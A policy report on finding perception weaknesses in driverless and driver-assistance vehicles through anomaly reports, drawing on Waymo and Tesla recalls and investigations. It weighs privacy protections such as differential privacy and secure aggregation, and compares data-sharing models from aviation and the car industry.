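| Police hand signals (2026) | 4,488 | Not stated | At least 1 collision | Finished November 6, start unknown |

The utility pole stood in a Phoenix alley, and an empty taxi hit it while pulling over. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

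- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge in front of it.
- The perception software gave it a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of the harm from hitting it.
- It was in the taxi's intended path.
- The taxi had no other object nearby to avoid.

A good investigation should produce such a list, because engineers can then search the map for other places where the same conditions might occur. Waymo changed both the software and the map within about two weeks. If no taxi hits a pole afterward, that alone won't show which change was responsible.

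The collisions with gates and chains took far longer to resolve. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions, the first from December 2022. Waymo reported nine more to the agency. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began. The software version that resolved the problem reached the whole fleet on December 26, 2024, and Waymo decided on a recall four months later. The filing attributes the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the barriers, so perception may explain only some of them.

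In the flood case, perception worked in that the taxi detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That day Waymo began keeping its taxis away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy but required an amended report describing the final one.

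The hand signal recall followed a collision in which a taxi obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

### Problems that continued after a repair

The school bus problem appeared with the software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how Waymo's taxis predicted what other road users would do. The taxis had a long-standing function for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, some taxis that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking a priority vehicle and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Replaying the same encounters through the previous version should expose this kind of error, because the older function caused trouble only when combined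 with the new predictions.

Waymo's fleet monitoring found the first known case, from September 22. In October, its engineers identified the cause while investigating a rise in the rate at which taxis passed stopped buses, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Of the recalls in the table, this is the closest example of a weakness being detected from fleet rates.

People outside the company had noticed too. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station aired video of a taxi driving around a school bus in September, and that a media report led NHTSA to open its investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents.

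Waymo installed the repair between November 5 and 17. The Austin district counted five violations in November and another on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November violations may have involved taxis that had not yet received the repair, but the December one happened after Waymo had finished installing it.

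An incident on January 12, 2026 had a different immediate cause. A taxi in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, and its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In a simple count of violations, this incident would look like another failure of the November update, although a person's wrong answer led to it. Engineers therefore have to investigate each post-repair event separately.

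In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, writes that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo reported completing the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. But schools close for the summer, and a taxi is cited only if someone catches the violation. Waymo's claim would be easier to judge if we knew how many stopped school buses its taxis encountered.

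The freeway recalls raise the same difficulty. In April 2026, six taxis drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events, and by June 29 every driverless vehicle had new software that addressed both problems.

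Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to Rivers. Nobody was hurt. Outsiders can't tell whether the update reduced the rate without knowing how many closures the taxis passed before and after June. Waymo has since stopped using freeways, so a lack of new incidents won't be evidence of a repair until its taxis return to them.

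### Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns the possible failure of an anomaly detector in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 driver assistance system that relies on cameras. The detector is software that should detect when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view and then warn the driver. It allegedly failed to detect the obstruction or warned the driver too late.

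NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes that Tesla had reported under the Standing General Order. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The estimated number of vehicles covered rose from 2.4 million to 3,203,754 (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla's responses revealed other crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

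The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labeling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes these gaps may have led to under-reporting, so the actual number of crashes could be higher than nine.

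In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that covers most of the steps from a cluster to a repair. Among other things, it asks for:

- the software version in each car at the time of its crash, and whether a later update would have helped
- video, simulated recreations of the driver's display, and renderings of the path that the software had planned
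- existing comparisons of performance across software versions
- monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, which gives a rough measure of exposure
- the number of correct and false detections of poor visibility
- the crash reduction that Tesla expected from each relevant change, and the reduction it achieved
- whether Tesla will file a recall for each change, and its reasons if not

Tesla had until August 12 to respond. If it can supply the figures from before and after each update, NHTSA could judge whether the repairs worked. The mileage will help only partly, because the agency did not ask Tesla to break it down by weather.

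### Emergency scenes

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. Some vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, while others had blocked ambulances or failed to recognize flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

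Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", ISO 21448's term for a weakness in a system that works as built. NHTSA wanted solutions by the end of July but specified no penalties (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*).

NHTSA didn't name the companies or identify the incidents, so outsiders can't tell who first noticed the pattern, how many events it took to notice it, or how long any repair has taken. They also can't tell whether the vehicles shared perception software or separately developed systems had the same difficulty with an unusual scene.

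### No known attack

None of these cases is known to be an attack, and no US recall or defect investigation appears to have traced a perception error to an adversarial input. The nearest precedent is a hacking case from 2015, when Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. It shows that a demonstrated vulnerability can lead to a recall before any criminal has used it. By contrast, McAfee's test with a taped speed limit sign led to no announced repair of the older cameras.

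Recall records would be a poor place to look for evidence of an attack. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but in all six Waymo filings cited here it is blank or marked "not reported". Waymo describes its software's error in another field, but that description could be the same whether a road crew left cones in an odd position or someone moved them to fool the car.

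## What anomaly reports reveal about people and how to limit it

An analyst wants the exact place, the time and a clip of the scene to tell a doctored sign from a dirty lens. These parts of an anomaly report also reveal the most about people. A single report may place a car outside a clinic or a mosque. The places people visit can reveal their religion, sexual orientation or habits, according to *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators.

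The clip can also show bystanders, such as a pedestrian or a neighbor at an open front door. The operator of a driverless taxi can identify a passenger who doesn't appear in the clip by looking up who booked the ride. A report can also incriminate a driver. For example, a report of a misread speed limit sign may show that the driver was speeding if it includes the car's speed.

### How a few places identify a person

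Reports that carry a code linking them to one vehicle are not anonymous, even with the owner's name removed. Suppose a city has 500,000 cars, and 200 of them pass a given sign in a given hour. One report with the place and hour leaves 200 candidates. If a second report with the same code comes from another such sign at another hour, the expected number of other cars that passed both is about 200 × 200 / 500,000 = 0.08. Two reports will therefore often single out one car. Neighbors who commute along the same road would overlap more, but a third report from an unusual place could separate them. Someone would need a second source, such as parking records, to identify the car's owner.

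The French privacy regulator, CNIL, has tried to re-identify people in real location data from data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The data contained codes instead of names, yet re-identification was almost automatic, according to CNIL's *Utilisation des données de localisation des véhicules connectés* (2026). An attacker can pick out one person's movements by place and time alone, infer where that person lives and works, and match the result with other data. CNIL therefore considers codes useful but generally insufficient protection.

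Anomaly reports are less frequent than the points in such a trail. Collecting the pass counts that an analyst needs for comparison poses a greater privacy risk if each car uploads a list of the signs it passed. In the earlier example, model A's cars sent 52 reports in 60,400 passes, so a complete log of passes would contain more than a thousand times as many locations as the reports.

### Three failures

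Nine former Tesla employees told Reuters that groups of staff privately shared recordings from customers' cars over an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022 (The National, *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars*, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the recordings showed the insides of garages and, in one case, a naked man approaching a car. Tesla's privacy notice described camera recordings as anonymous, but several employees said that a company program could show where a video came from (IAPP, *Former Tesla employees allegedly circulated videos of customers captured by their vehicle*, 2023).

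The evidence consists of interviews. Reuters could not obtain any of the recordings, and some former employees said they had seen colleagues share images only for legitimate work (PetaPixel, *Tesla Staff Shared Sensitive Images Captured by Customers’ Cars*, 2023). The day after the Reuters report, a Tesla owner filed a proposed class action (Mollman, *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations*, 2023). US senators Markey and Blumenthal asked Tesla why its safeguards had failed and whether executives had known.

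Volkswagen's software company, Cariad, left information on 800,000 electric cars accessible online to people outside the company for months, including the owners' contact details, according to CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024). For 460,000 of the cars, the location was accurate to 10 centimeters. A configuration error in two applications exposed the data, and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, alerted Cariad on November 26, 2024, after a tip from a whistleblower (Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks*).

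Motor1 reported that the data covered 35 Hamburg police cars and drivers at the US air base in Ramstein. One German mayor found that her car had recorded its position every time she switched it off, according to TechRadar's *Over 800,000 electric car owners and drivers may have had private info*. Cariad corrected the error quickly and said it did not combine the data to profile individuals. Parking positions reveal where people live and work, and finding misread signs does not require them.

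The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that General Motors had collected and sold precise locations and driving behavior from millions of vehicles without adequate notice or consent. Data brokers could sell the information to insurers, which could charge drivers more if they often sped or braked hard (Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026)). Hard braking is also one of the signs that a car may have missed a hazard, so an insurer could blame the driver for a software weakness that the same record could help an engineer find.

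GM ended the program less than two months after The New York Times exposed it. The FTC's final order bans GM for five years from disclosing location and driving behavior data to consumer reporting agencies, which include such brokers. For 20 years, GM must also get express consent before collecting data from connected vehicles, with some exceptions, and let customers see and delete their data.

Researchers at Northeastern University and Consumer Reports found that 19 of 21 major carmakers collected customers' private data and shared it widely, according to Smalley's *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties* (2026). Seven of the 30 phone apps the researchers tested sent information such as names, email addresses or precise locations to outside companies.

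### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a car's location whenever someone can link the car to an identifiable person, for example through its registration or a rental contract. If a rental car breaks down between rentals, its location isn't personal data, because no customer is using it.

A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, puts a connected car in the same category as a phone or computer. A company usually needs the user's consent before reading data from it, unless the data is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. In CNIL's example, a rental company that wants to use location data to improve its service must ask the renter first. Anomaly reports meant to improve perception software would probably need consent for the same reason. The EDPB adds that someone who refuses consent must still be able to buy and drive the car.

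Refusals slow data collection but don't necessarily bias the results. If half of A's owners refuse, a cluster of reports takes about twice as long to build up. The number of reports per pass stays meaningful as long as the manufacturer counts only passes by cars that can report. It could still mislead if consenting owners drive at different times or in different conditions from those who refuse.

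A law requiring anomaly reports could provide a different legal basis. CNIL cites eCall, the EU system that automatically calls emergency services after a serious crash. eCall processes the car's last three positions because a regulation requires it.

The EDPB says companies generally may not process data outside the vehicle if it reveals a traffic offense, such as speed combined with location. A manufacturer could leave the car's speed out of a report on a misread speed limit, but engineers could still estimate the car's speed from the clip.

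A driver's consent does not cover pedestrians, who may not notice that a car has filmed them. CNIL's *Compte rendu du troisième atelier de travail sur les caméras embarquées* (2025) records the industry's views on this from a discussion with CNIL in September 2025. One carmaker uses symbols on its vehicles. Another objected that people could hardly read small stickers on a moving car, and a third said it couldn't flash the headlights whenever a camera came on. None of the carmakers had yet received a request specifically about camera images, perhaps because few people know which car filmed them.

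These rules may change. On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for simplifying them, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

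### Who can ask for the data

Since September 12, 2025, the EU Data Act has given a vehicle's users, and companies they choose, a right to data the vehicle generates. Under the European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025), this right covers raw camera and lidar data but not the results of object detection. An owner could therefore ask for the picture of a misread sign but not the software's wrong reading of it.

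The right also excludes data that a car processes internally and immediately deletes. Privacy regulators recommend such processing, but it leaves owners and independent workshops with less to examine. The Commission encourages carmakers to consider these workshops' needs when deciding whether data such as speed and location should be retrievable. Renault Group's *EU DATA ACT* (2025), for example, lists a location history with a new entry every three seconds, or about every 40 meters at city speed.

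China's provisions on automotive data took effect on October 1, 2021. They recommend processing data in the vehicle, collecting nothing by default, and using no more precision than a function needs. If, for safety reasons, a company sends out footage of people outside the car and cannot get their consent, it must make them unidentifiable, for instance by deleting the images or obscuring faces.

In China, footage of a vehicle's surroundings that includes faces or license plates counts as "important data". Companies must store it in the country and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. A manufacturer that sells the same model in China and Europe may therefore have to look for a shared weakness in two separate collections of clips. Anomaly totals without images or personal data would be easier to compare.

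### Sending less from each car

The simplest safeguard is to run the anomaly detector inside the car and upload nothing when it finds no conflict. CNIL likewise recommends that, where the purpose allows, a car process its location data internally and send it only after an event such as a breakdown. Of A's 400 passes by the suspicious sign, the 360 without an anomaly would then leave no images on the manufacturer's servers.

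For a misread sign, the car can crop the image to the sign and its immediate surroundings. This removes most bystanders and keeps the pixels engineers need for a replay. Cropping won't protect a missed pedestrian, because engineers need the pedestrian's image to replay the error. The car can blur the face, but this may change how the perception software responds. Blurring also depends on face-detection software, and if that software shares a network with the driving software, it may miss the same person and leave the face unblurred in the upload.

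Vehicle codes need protection too. The car could use a secret key to calculate a new code for each sign and each month, instead of keeping a permanent one. The analyst could then count the different cars at one sign but could not follow a car to the next. However, a car with a cracked lens would look like a different car at every sign, so the analyst would have to rely on the sensor warnings in its reports to detect the fault.

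Deleting data early limits the damage from a leak. A's cluster took a month to build up, so the manufacturer has to keep the basic reports at least that long. It could delete most clips once engineers have reproduced the error, and keep only the totals as a baseline for later months. It may have to keep some clips longer for a recall or lawsuit. CNIL allows companies to archive data for such purposes if they restrict access.

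### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one contributor, usually by adding random noise. A method $M$ meets privacy level $\varepsilon$ if the following holds for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one car's answer, and for any set of results $S$:

$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, seeing the result can raise the odds that a particular car had an anomaly by a factor of at most 2.7. Someone who thought this 10% likely beforehand would then think it at most about 23% likely.

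Take A's 40 reports in 400 passes, and assume that 400 different cars each passed the sign once. In the central method, the manufacturer collects the true answers and adds noise to the total before sharing it. Changing one car's answer changes the total by at most 1, so the manufacturer can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of $1/\varepsilon$. Its standard deviation is:

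$$SD_{\text{central}} = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon} \approx 1.4$$

In the local method, the manufacturer never sees the true answers. Each car sends its real answer, yes or no, with probability $p = e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon}) \approx 0.73$, and the opposite answer otherwise. Even if no car had an anomaly, about 108 of the 400 would say yes. With A's 40 anomalies, the expected number is about 126. The manufacturer can estimate the true number $k$ from the number of yes answers $Y$ among $n$ cars:

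$$\hat{k} = \frac{Y-n(1-p)}{2p-1} \qquad\qquad SD_{\text{local}} = \frac{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}{2p-1} \approx 19$$

| Who adds the noise | Who sees the true answers | Standard deviation | Where 95% of estimates would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer, to the total | The manufacturer | 1.4 | About 37 to 43 |
| Each car, to its own answer | No one outside the car | 19 | About 2 to 78 |

The cluster is easy to see with the central method but hard to see with the local method, where an estimate of 40 is only about two standard deviations above zero. If a manufacturer checked 50,000 harmless signs with 400 passes each, roughly 900 would look at least as suspicious by chance. More passes help because the number of anomalies grows faster than the noise. The estimate for A's sign would be five standard deviations above zero after about 2,300 passes, which would take almost six months at 400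 passes a month.

The central method also makes small clusters harder to detect. Without noise, three reports at an average sign on one day were strong evidence. With noise, about 1,200 of 50,000 signs would show three or more reports even if no car had sent any. To keep the chance of even one false cluster below 5%, the analyst would have to wait until a sign showed about 13 reports.

Both results depend on each car answering once. If a commuter's car could contribute 20 reports from the same sign and $\varepsilon = 1$ had to protect them all together, the standard deviation of the central method's noise would rise to 28. The manufacturer can avoid this by counting only one report per car. The problem is harder to avoid with the local method, because a car answers at every sign it passes and each answer reveals a little more. Ten answers at $\varepsilon = 1$ add up to $\varepsilon = 10$,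 which gives almost no privacy guarantee.

### Hiding the answers without losing the total

Secure aggregation lets a server learn a total without seeing the individual answers. Each pair of cars agrees on a secret random number, which one car adds to its answer and the other subtracts. Suppose that three cars have the answers 1, 0 and 0, and that their secret numbers are 7 for cars 1 and 2, 4 for cars 1 and 3, and 9 for cars 2 and 3:

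- Car 1 sends 1 + 7 + 4 = 12.
- Car 2 sends 0 − 7 + 9 = 2.
- Car 3 sends 0 − 4 − 9 = −13.

The server adds these up and gets 1, the correct total. A real system uses much larger random numbers, so a single message reveals nothing about the answer behind it.

If each car also adds a small share of the noise, the total can have a standard deviation of about 1.4, as in the central method, without the manufacturer seeing any true answer. This combination suits A's sign better than either method alone but is more complicated to run. If car 3 enters a tunnel before sending its message, the server gets a total of 14, so the system needs a way to remove the missing car's secret numbers. A tampered car could also send 500 instead of 1 without anyone noticing, unless every car must prove that its hidden answer is 0 or 1.

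Even if cars hide their answers to a question about a sign, a server operator who can see which cars answered also learns which cars passed the sign. Cars could avoid this by sending one list for all the signs in a city, with zeros for the signs they didn't pass.

### Why the exact place matters

Another way to protect drivers is to report an area instead of an exact position. CNIL suggests cells whose size depends on traffic density. A manufacturer can also withhold any count based on too few cars.

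This may still reveal a problem while hiding its cause. The simulated street that Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues used for their mapping test had 33 signs along 1.2 kilometers. If each report named only the street and A's cars passed every sign 400 times, they would send about 43 reports in 13,200 passes. That rate, 0.32%, is still 16 times A's usual rate, so an analyst would know that something on the street was causing problems for A's cars. But an inspector would have to check 33 signs, and engineers wouldn't know which sign's image to replay.

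A smaller cluster of three reports from a doctored sign would be hard to notice, because the other 32 signs would produce two or three false alarms anyway. Larger areas therefore work least well when there are few reports, which is when a manufacturer has the best chance of stopping a weakness early.

The time of a report is easier to make less precise. The week of the first report may be enough to link a cluster to a software update, and the hour of day to recognize low sun. Cars could contribute to separate counts by week and by hour of day, so that no record shows when a particular car passed.

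### Asking for detail only after a cluster appears

A manufacturer could collect noisy counts first and request images only of signs with high counts. Cars would use secure aggregation to add their anomalies to a count for each sign and software version, while the clips stayed on the cars. If the count for one sign passed a threshold, the server would request cropped images of that sign from A's cars and stop once engineers had enough.

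This fits the advice from privacy regulators. The EDPB, for instance, would allow a service that tracks stolen cars to receive a car's location only after someone has declared the theft. Similarly, vehicles in the mapping system of Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues already upload their detections after one of them has reported a change.

The invented fleet from earlier makes 1,000,000 passes a day and raises one false alarm per 10,000 passes. If it attached a clip to every report, it would upload about 3,000 clips a month from places where perception was correct. With the threshold of 13 reports, it would rarely send an image from a harmless sign unless false alarms kept recurring there.

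This approach delays detection. A's cars send about 1.3 reports a day from the suspicious sign, so reaching 13 reports takes ten days. A threshold of six would cut this to less than five days. The noise alone would then flag about 60 harmless signs, but collecting ten cropped images from each would still be far less intrusive than collecting 3,000 clips. These times assume a single count at the end of the wait. Publishing a new count every day would reveal more about each car unless more noise were added.

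Some evidence would disappear before the request arrived, since a road crew might remove its cones or an attacker might peel off the sticker. Cars could store their clips in encrypted form for 30 days, so that the server could still request one from an earlier pass. The owner would then need an easy way to erase them before selling the car. The design doesn't work at all for moving hazards, such as the towed pickup that two Waymo taxis hit, so collisions and near misses need a separate rule that lets a car send its clip immediately.

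Silent failures are harder to reconcile with privacy, because a car can't count failures it doesn't detect. The random sample of passes suggested earlier would catch some of them, but at one pass in a thousand, this fleet would upload 1,000 clips a day, ten times its number of false alarms. For mapped signs, cars could send only the part of the image where the sign should be. Finding missed pedestrians this way would still require images of whole streets, because their positions aren't known in advance.

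Finally, someone could misuse the request. A person who forged enough reports about a sign outside a clinic could make passing cars film the entrance. Cropping limits what the images would show, and signed reports make forgery harder. The manufacturer should also have an employee approve each request and set an end date, so that forged reports can't keep cars filming the same place indefinitely.

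## Who should hold the reports and who may see them

Each manufacturer could keep its own anomaly reports, either sharing nothing or sharing only its findings through an industry group. Alternatively, a regulator could collect the reports, or an independent body could pool them. The choice determines whether anyone can compare vehicle models at the same place. In the earlier example, model A's manufacturer knows that 10% of A's passes by one sign produced a report. With only its own reports, it doesn't know that model B's cars had far less trouble there, so it can't tell how much of the problem lies in its own cars.

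### When a warning stays inside one company

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

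The earlier flight is like a perception anomaly that doesn't lead to a crash. One airline knew about a dangerous place, but the people who died were flying with a different airline.

A manufacturer still has good reasons to keep its reports in-house. It has the software needed to replay a clip, it can act within hours, and no other organization receives people's locations. Waymo found the cause of its school bus problem while investigating a rise in its own fleet's rates. But if a doctored sign causes an anomaly, every other manufacturer has to discover the sign separately.

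### How aviation protects people who report

After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting program. It soon asked NASA to receive the reports, because it expected people to report more freely if their names never reached the regulator. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) started in April 1976. Anyone may submit a report, though most come from pilots.

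The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protections:

- NASA removes details that could identify the people involved. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt and keeps no copy.
- The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports and does not use them to punish anyone.
- If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record it. But it imposes no fine or license suspension if the violation was accidental, the person has had no other in five years, and the person reported it to NASA within 10 days.
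- Crimes and accidents fall outside these protections, and NASA passes such reports on with the names included.

ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. Of the 36 alerts it issued in February 2026, 13 concerned an airport's facilities or procedures and 5 concerned aircraft or their equipment, so reports can be used to identify problems with either airports or aircraft. They can't be used to calculate how often problems occur, because people don't report uneventful landings.

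NASA says ASRS considerably influenced a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

Safety analysts screen every ASRS report, and ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. The hypothetical fleet described earlier would send about 3,000 false alarms a month from signs alone. Four such fleets would send more reports than ASRS handles, so a program would have to group them before anyone read them.

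A second aviation scheme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), looks for common problems in data from across the industry. The FAA and the aviation industry have run it since 2007 with MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, as an independent third party, according to NHTSA's *PARTS*. ASIAS became the model for a similar partnership among carmakers.

Aviation's protections would need some changes to work for cars. A pilot decides whether to report and may fear losing a license, but a car sends its report automatically. The risk from reporting falls on the manufacturer, which could reduce the number of reports by making the anomaly detector less sensitive. A rule modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System could lower the penalty for a manufacturer that promptly reports a weakness while still requiring it to repair the cars.

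### PARTS, the carmakers' partnership with NHTSA

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) began in 2018. Thirteen manufacturers, including Tesla and Volkswagen, have contributed data, and together they account for about 90% of new vehicle sales in the United States. Membership is voluntary, and the Department of Transportation funds the partnership.

MITRE receives and analyzes the data. According to MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025), NHTSA sees only combined results, while each manufacturer also gets a private comparison of its own vehicles with the group. MITRE (2025) also assures members that nobody will use the shared data for competitive advantage.

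Rivals have agreed to share a great deal under these terms. MITRE has linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles across 168 models with police reports on 21.2 million crashes. Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without it. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. When PARTS used each vehicle's mileage to account for exposure, it estimated a 50% reduction, close to the 48% from its usual crash-based method.

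PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) shows how pooled data can reveal where a system may work less well. Among vehicles that ran into the one ahead, 20.5% of those in crashes on straight roads had automatic emergency braking, compared with 25.4% of those in crashes on curves. The comparison group was vehicles hit from behind, because their own automatic braking could hardly have prevented the crash. Their share was almost the same on straight roads (37.9%) and curves (37.3%). Emergency braking therefore seems to prevent a smaller share of these crashes on curves.

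The study could not determine whether the systems were switched on, and it did not fully account for exposure or driving behavior. It shows that emergency braking may work less well on curves, but not which manufacturers' systems performed worst, so buyers cannot use it to decide which cars to avoid. To keep results anonymous, PARTS requires data from at least three manufacturers in each vehicle segment, such as small SUVs.

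PARTS would need new data and new members to study perception anomalies. Its published studies use equipment lists, crash reports and mileage, not counts of misread signs. Only car manufacturers can join for now, which excludes companies that supply perception systems. Waymo is not among the 13 contributors, and Tesla was not among the nine that supplied data for the 2026 study.

### Auto-ISAC, the industry's security group

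Car companies share information about security threats through the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC). It has more than 80 member companies, according to NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, in *Auto-ISAC Cybersecurity Summit Keynote*. Its members account for more than 99% of light-duty vehicles in North America, according to Auto-ISAC's *Enhancing Automotive Cybersecurity* (2023). Unlike PARTS, it admits suppliers, and Bosch, Aptiv and Harman had seats on its board in 2023.

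Members share vulnerabilities on a private platform, anonymously if they wish, and can send each other requests for information. Model A's manufacturer could ask whether other companies' cars had trouble with the same sign, and each company could search its own records without handing them over. This would be quick, but it depends on someone asking and on the other companies having counted how often their cars passed the sign. An anonymous "yes" would also leave out the vehicle model, which is the most useful part of the answer.

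Contracts can make it hard for companies to share information even when they want to. Auto-ISAC's *Driving a Secure Future* (2022) describes a formal commitment to share security information and a legal "release document" to help members share earlier despite existing contracts. Such a document could help if a carmaker found a shared weakness in a supplier's software but had agreed to keep the supplier's information secret.

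Simshauser thanked the group's members for helping to avoid major cyber incidents involving vehicles. Nobody can say how much sharing contributed to this, and outsiders cannot easily judge a group whose exchanges are private.

Companies also need common terms to compare attacks. Auto-ISAC maintains the Automotive Threat Matrix, an online catalog of verified methods for attacking vehicles, sorted under 14 tactics. People outside the group can help update it, according to *Cybersecurity Preparedness Through Collaboration* (Francy, Thompson and Garback, 2026). An example in the matrix's user guide traces an attack from an outdated encryption protocol to unprotected passwords. An entry for a doctored sign would need different details, such as the printed pattern, the camera and the version of the perception software.

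NHTSA has invited Auto-ISAC's members to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the agency too. The invitation is broad enough to cover a sign that fools a car's software, but it creates no duty to report one. Simshauser also pointed to a June 2025 executive order on cybersecurity that covers AI and software suppliers, which he called key areas for the car industry. But his warning about AI concerned attackers who use it, not attacks that fool perception software.

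### Telling a weak vehicle model from an odd sign

Suppose a third manufacturer's model C also drives past A's suspicious sign, and all three models send reports on 0.02% of their passes elsewhere. The figures for C are invented, like those for A and B.

| Vehicle model | Passes at the sign | Reports | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| B | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| C | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| All three | 1,500 | 45 | 3% |

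If an independent body followed PARTS's rules, NHTSA would see only the combined rate in the last row. That rate is 150 times the usual one, so the agency might conclude that the sign confuses cars in general. A's manufacturer would see the combined rate and its own row, and learn that its cars do worse than the group. Only the independent body could see that A differs sharply from both of the others.

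| Who holds the reports | Who can see that A differs from B and C | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Each manufacturer | Nobody | No data from other brands |
| A regulator | The regulator | Manufacturers may make their detectors less sensitive |
| An independent body with PARTS's rules | The body, and partly A's manufacturer | The regulator sees only the combined rate |
| An industry security group | Its members, if enough of them answer | Answers are voluntary and may be anonymous |

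Supporters of confidentiality can point to ASRS, which hides the reporter and still publishes the hazard. That works because a pilot's name is rarely needed to understand a confusing approach. A report can also identify a faulty type of aircraft without exposing one airline, since many airlines fly it. But a vehicle model usually has only one manufacturer, so hiding the manufacturer means hiding the model too, and readers can no longer see the difference between A and B.

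An independent body is therefore the most promising holder of the reports, but it needs permission to name a vehicle model to the regulator. It could tell A's manufacturer at once, and tell NHTSA after a fixed period, or immediately if the sign is a stop sign.

Under PARTS's current rules, A's manufacturer could block this. Each member has one vote, and according to NHTSA, decisions require everyone's agreement. A member can also leave at any time. Either the manufacturers would have to accept the naming rule before anyone knew whose cars it would affect first, or Congress would have to impose it.

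### Lawsuits and unflattering numbers

An anomaly report can show that a manufacturer knew about a problem before someone was hurt. A company that expects its reports to be used against it in court may prefer to collect fewer of them. Companies already ask NHTSA to keep parts of their mandatory crash reports confidential.

The FAA's rules protect a pilot's report but not the event it describes. A law for cars could likewise keep the pooled data out of court while leaving the original recordings available to injured people and their lawyers.

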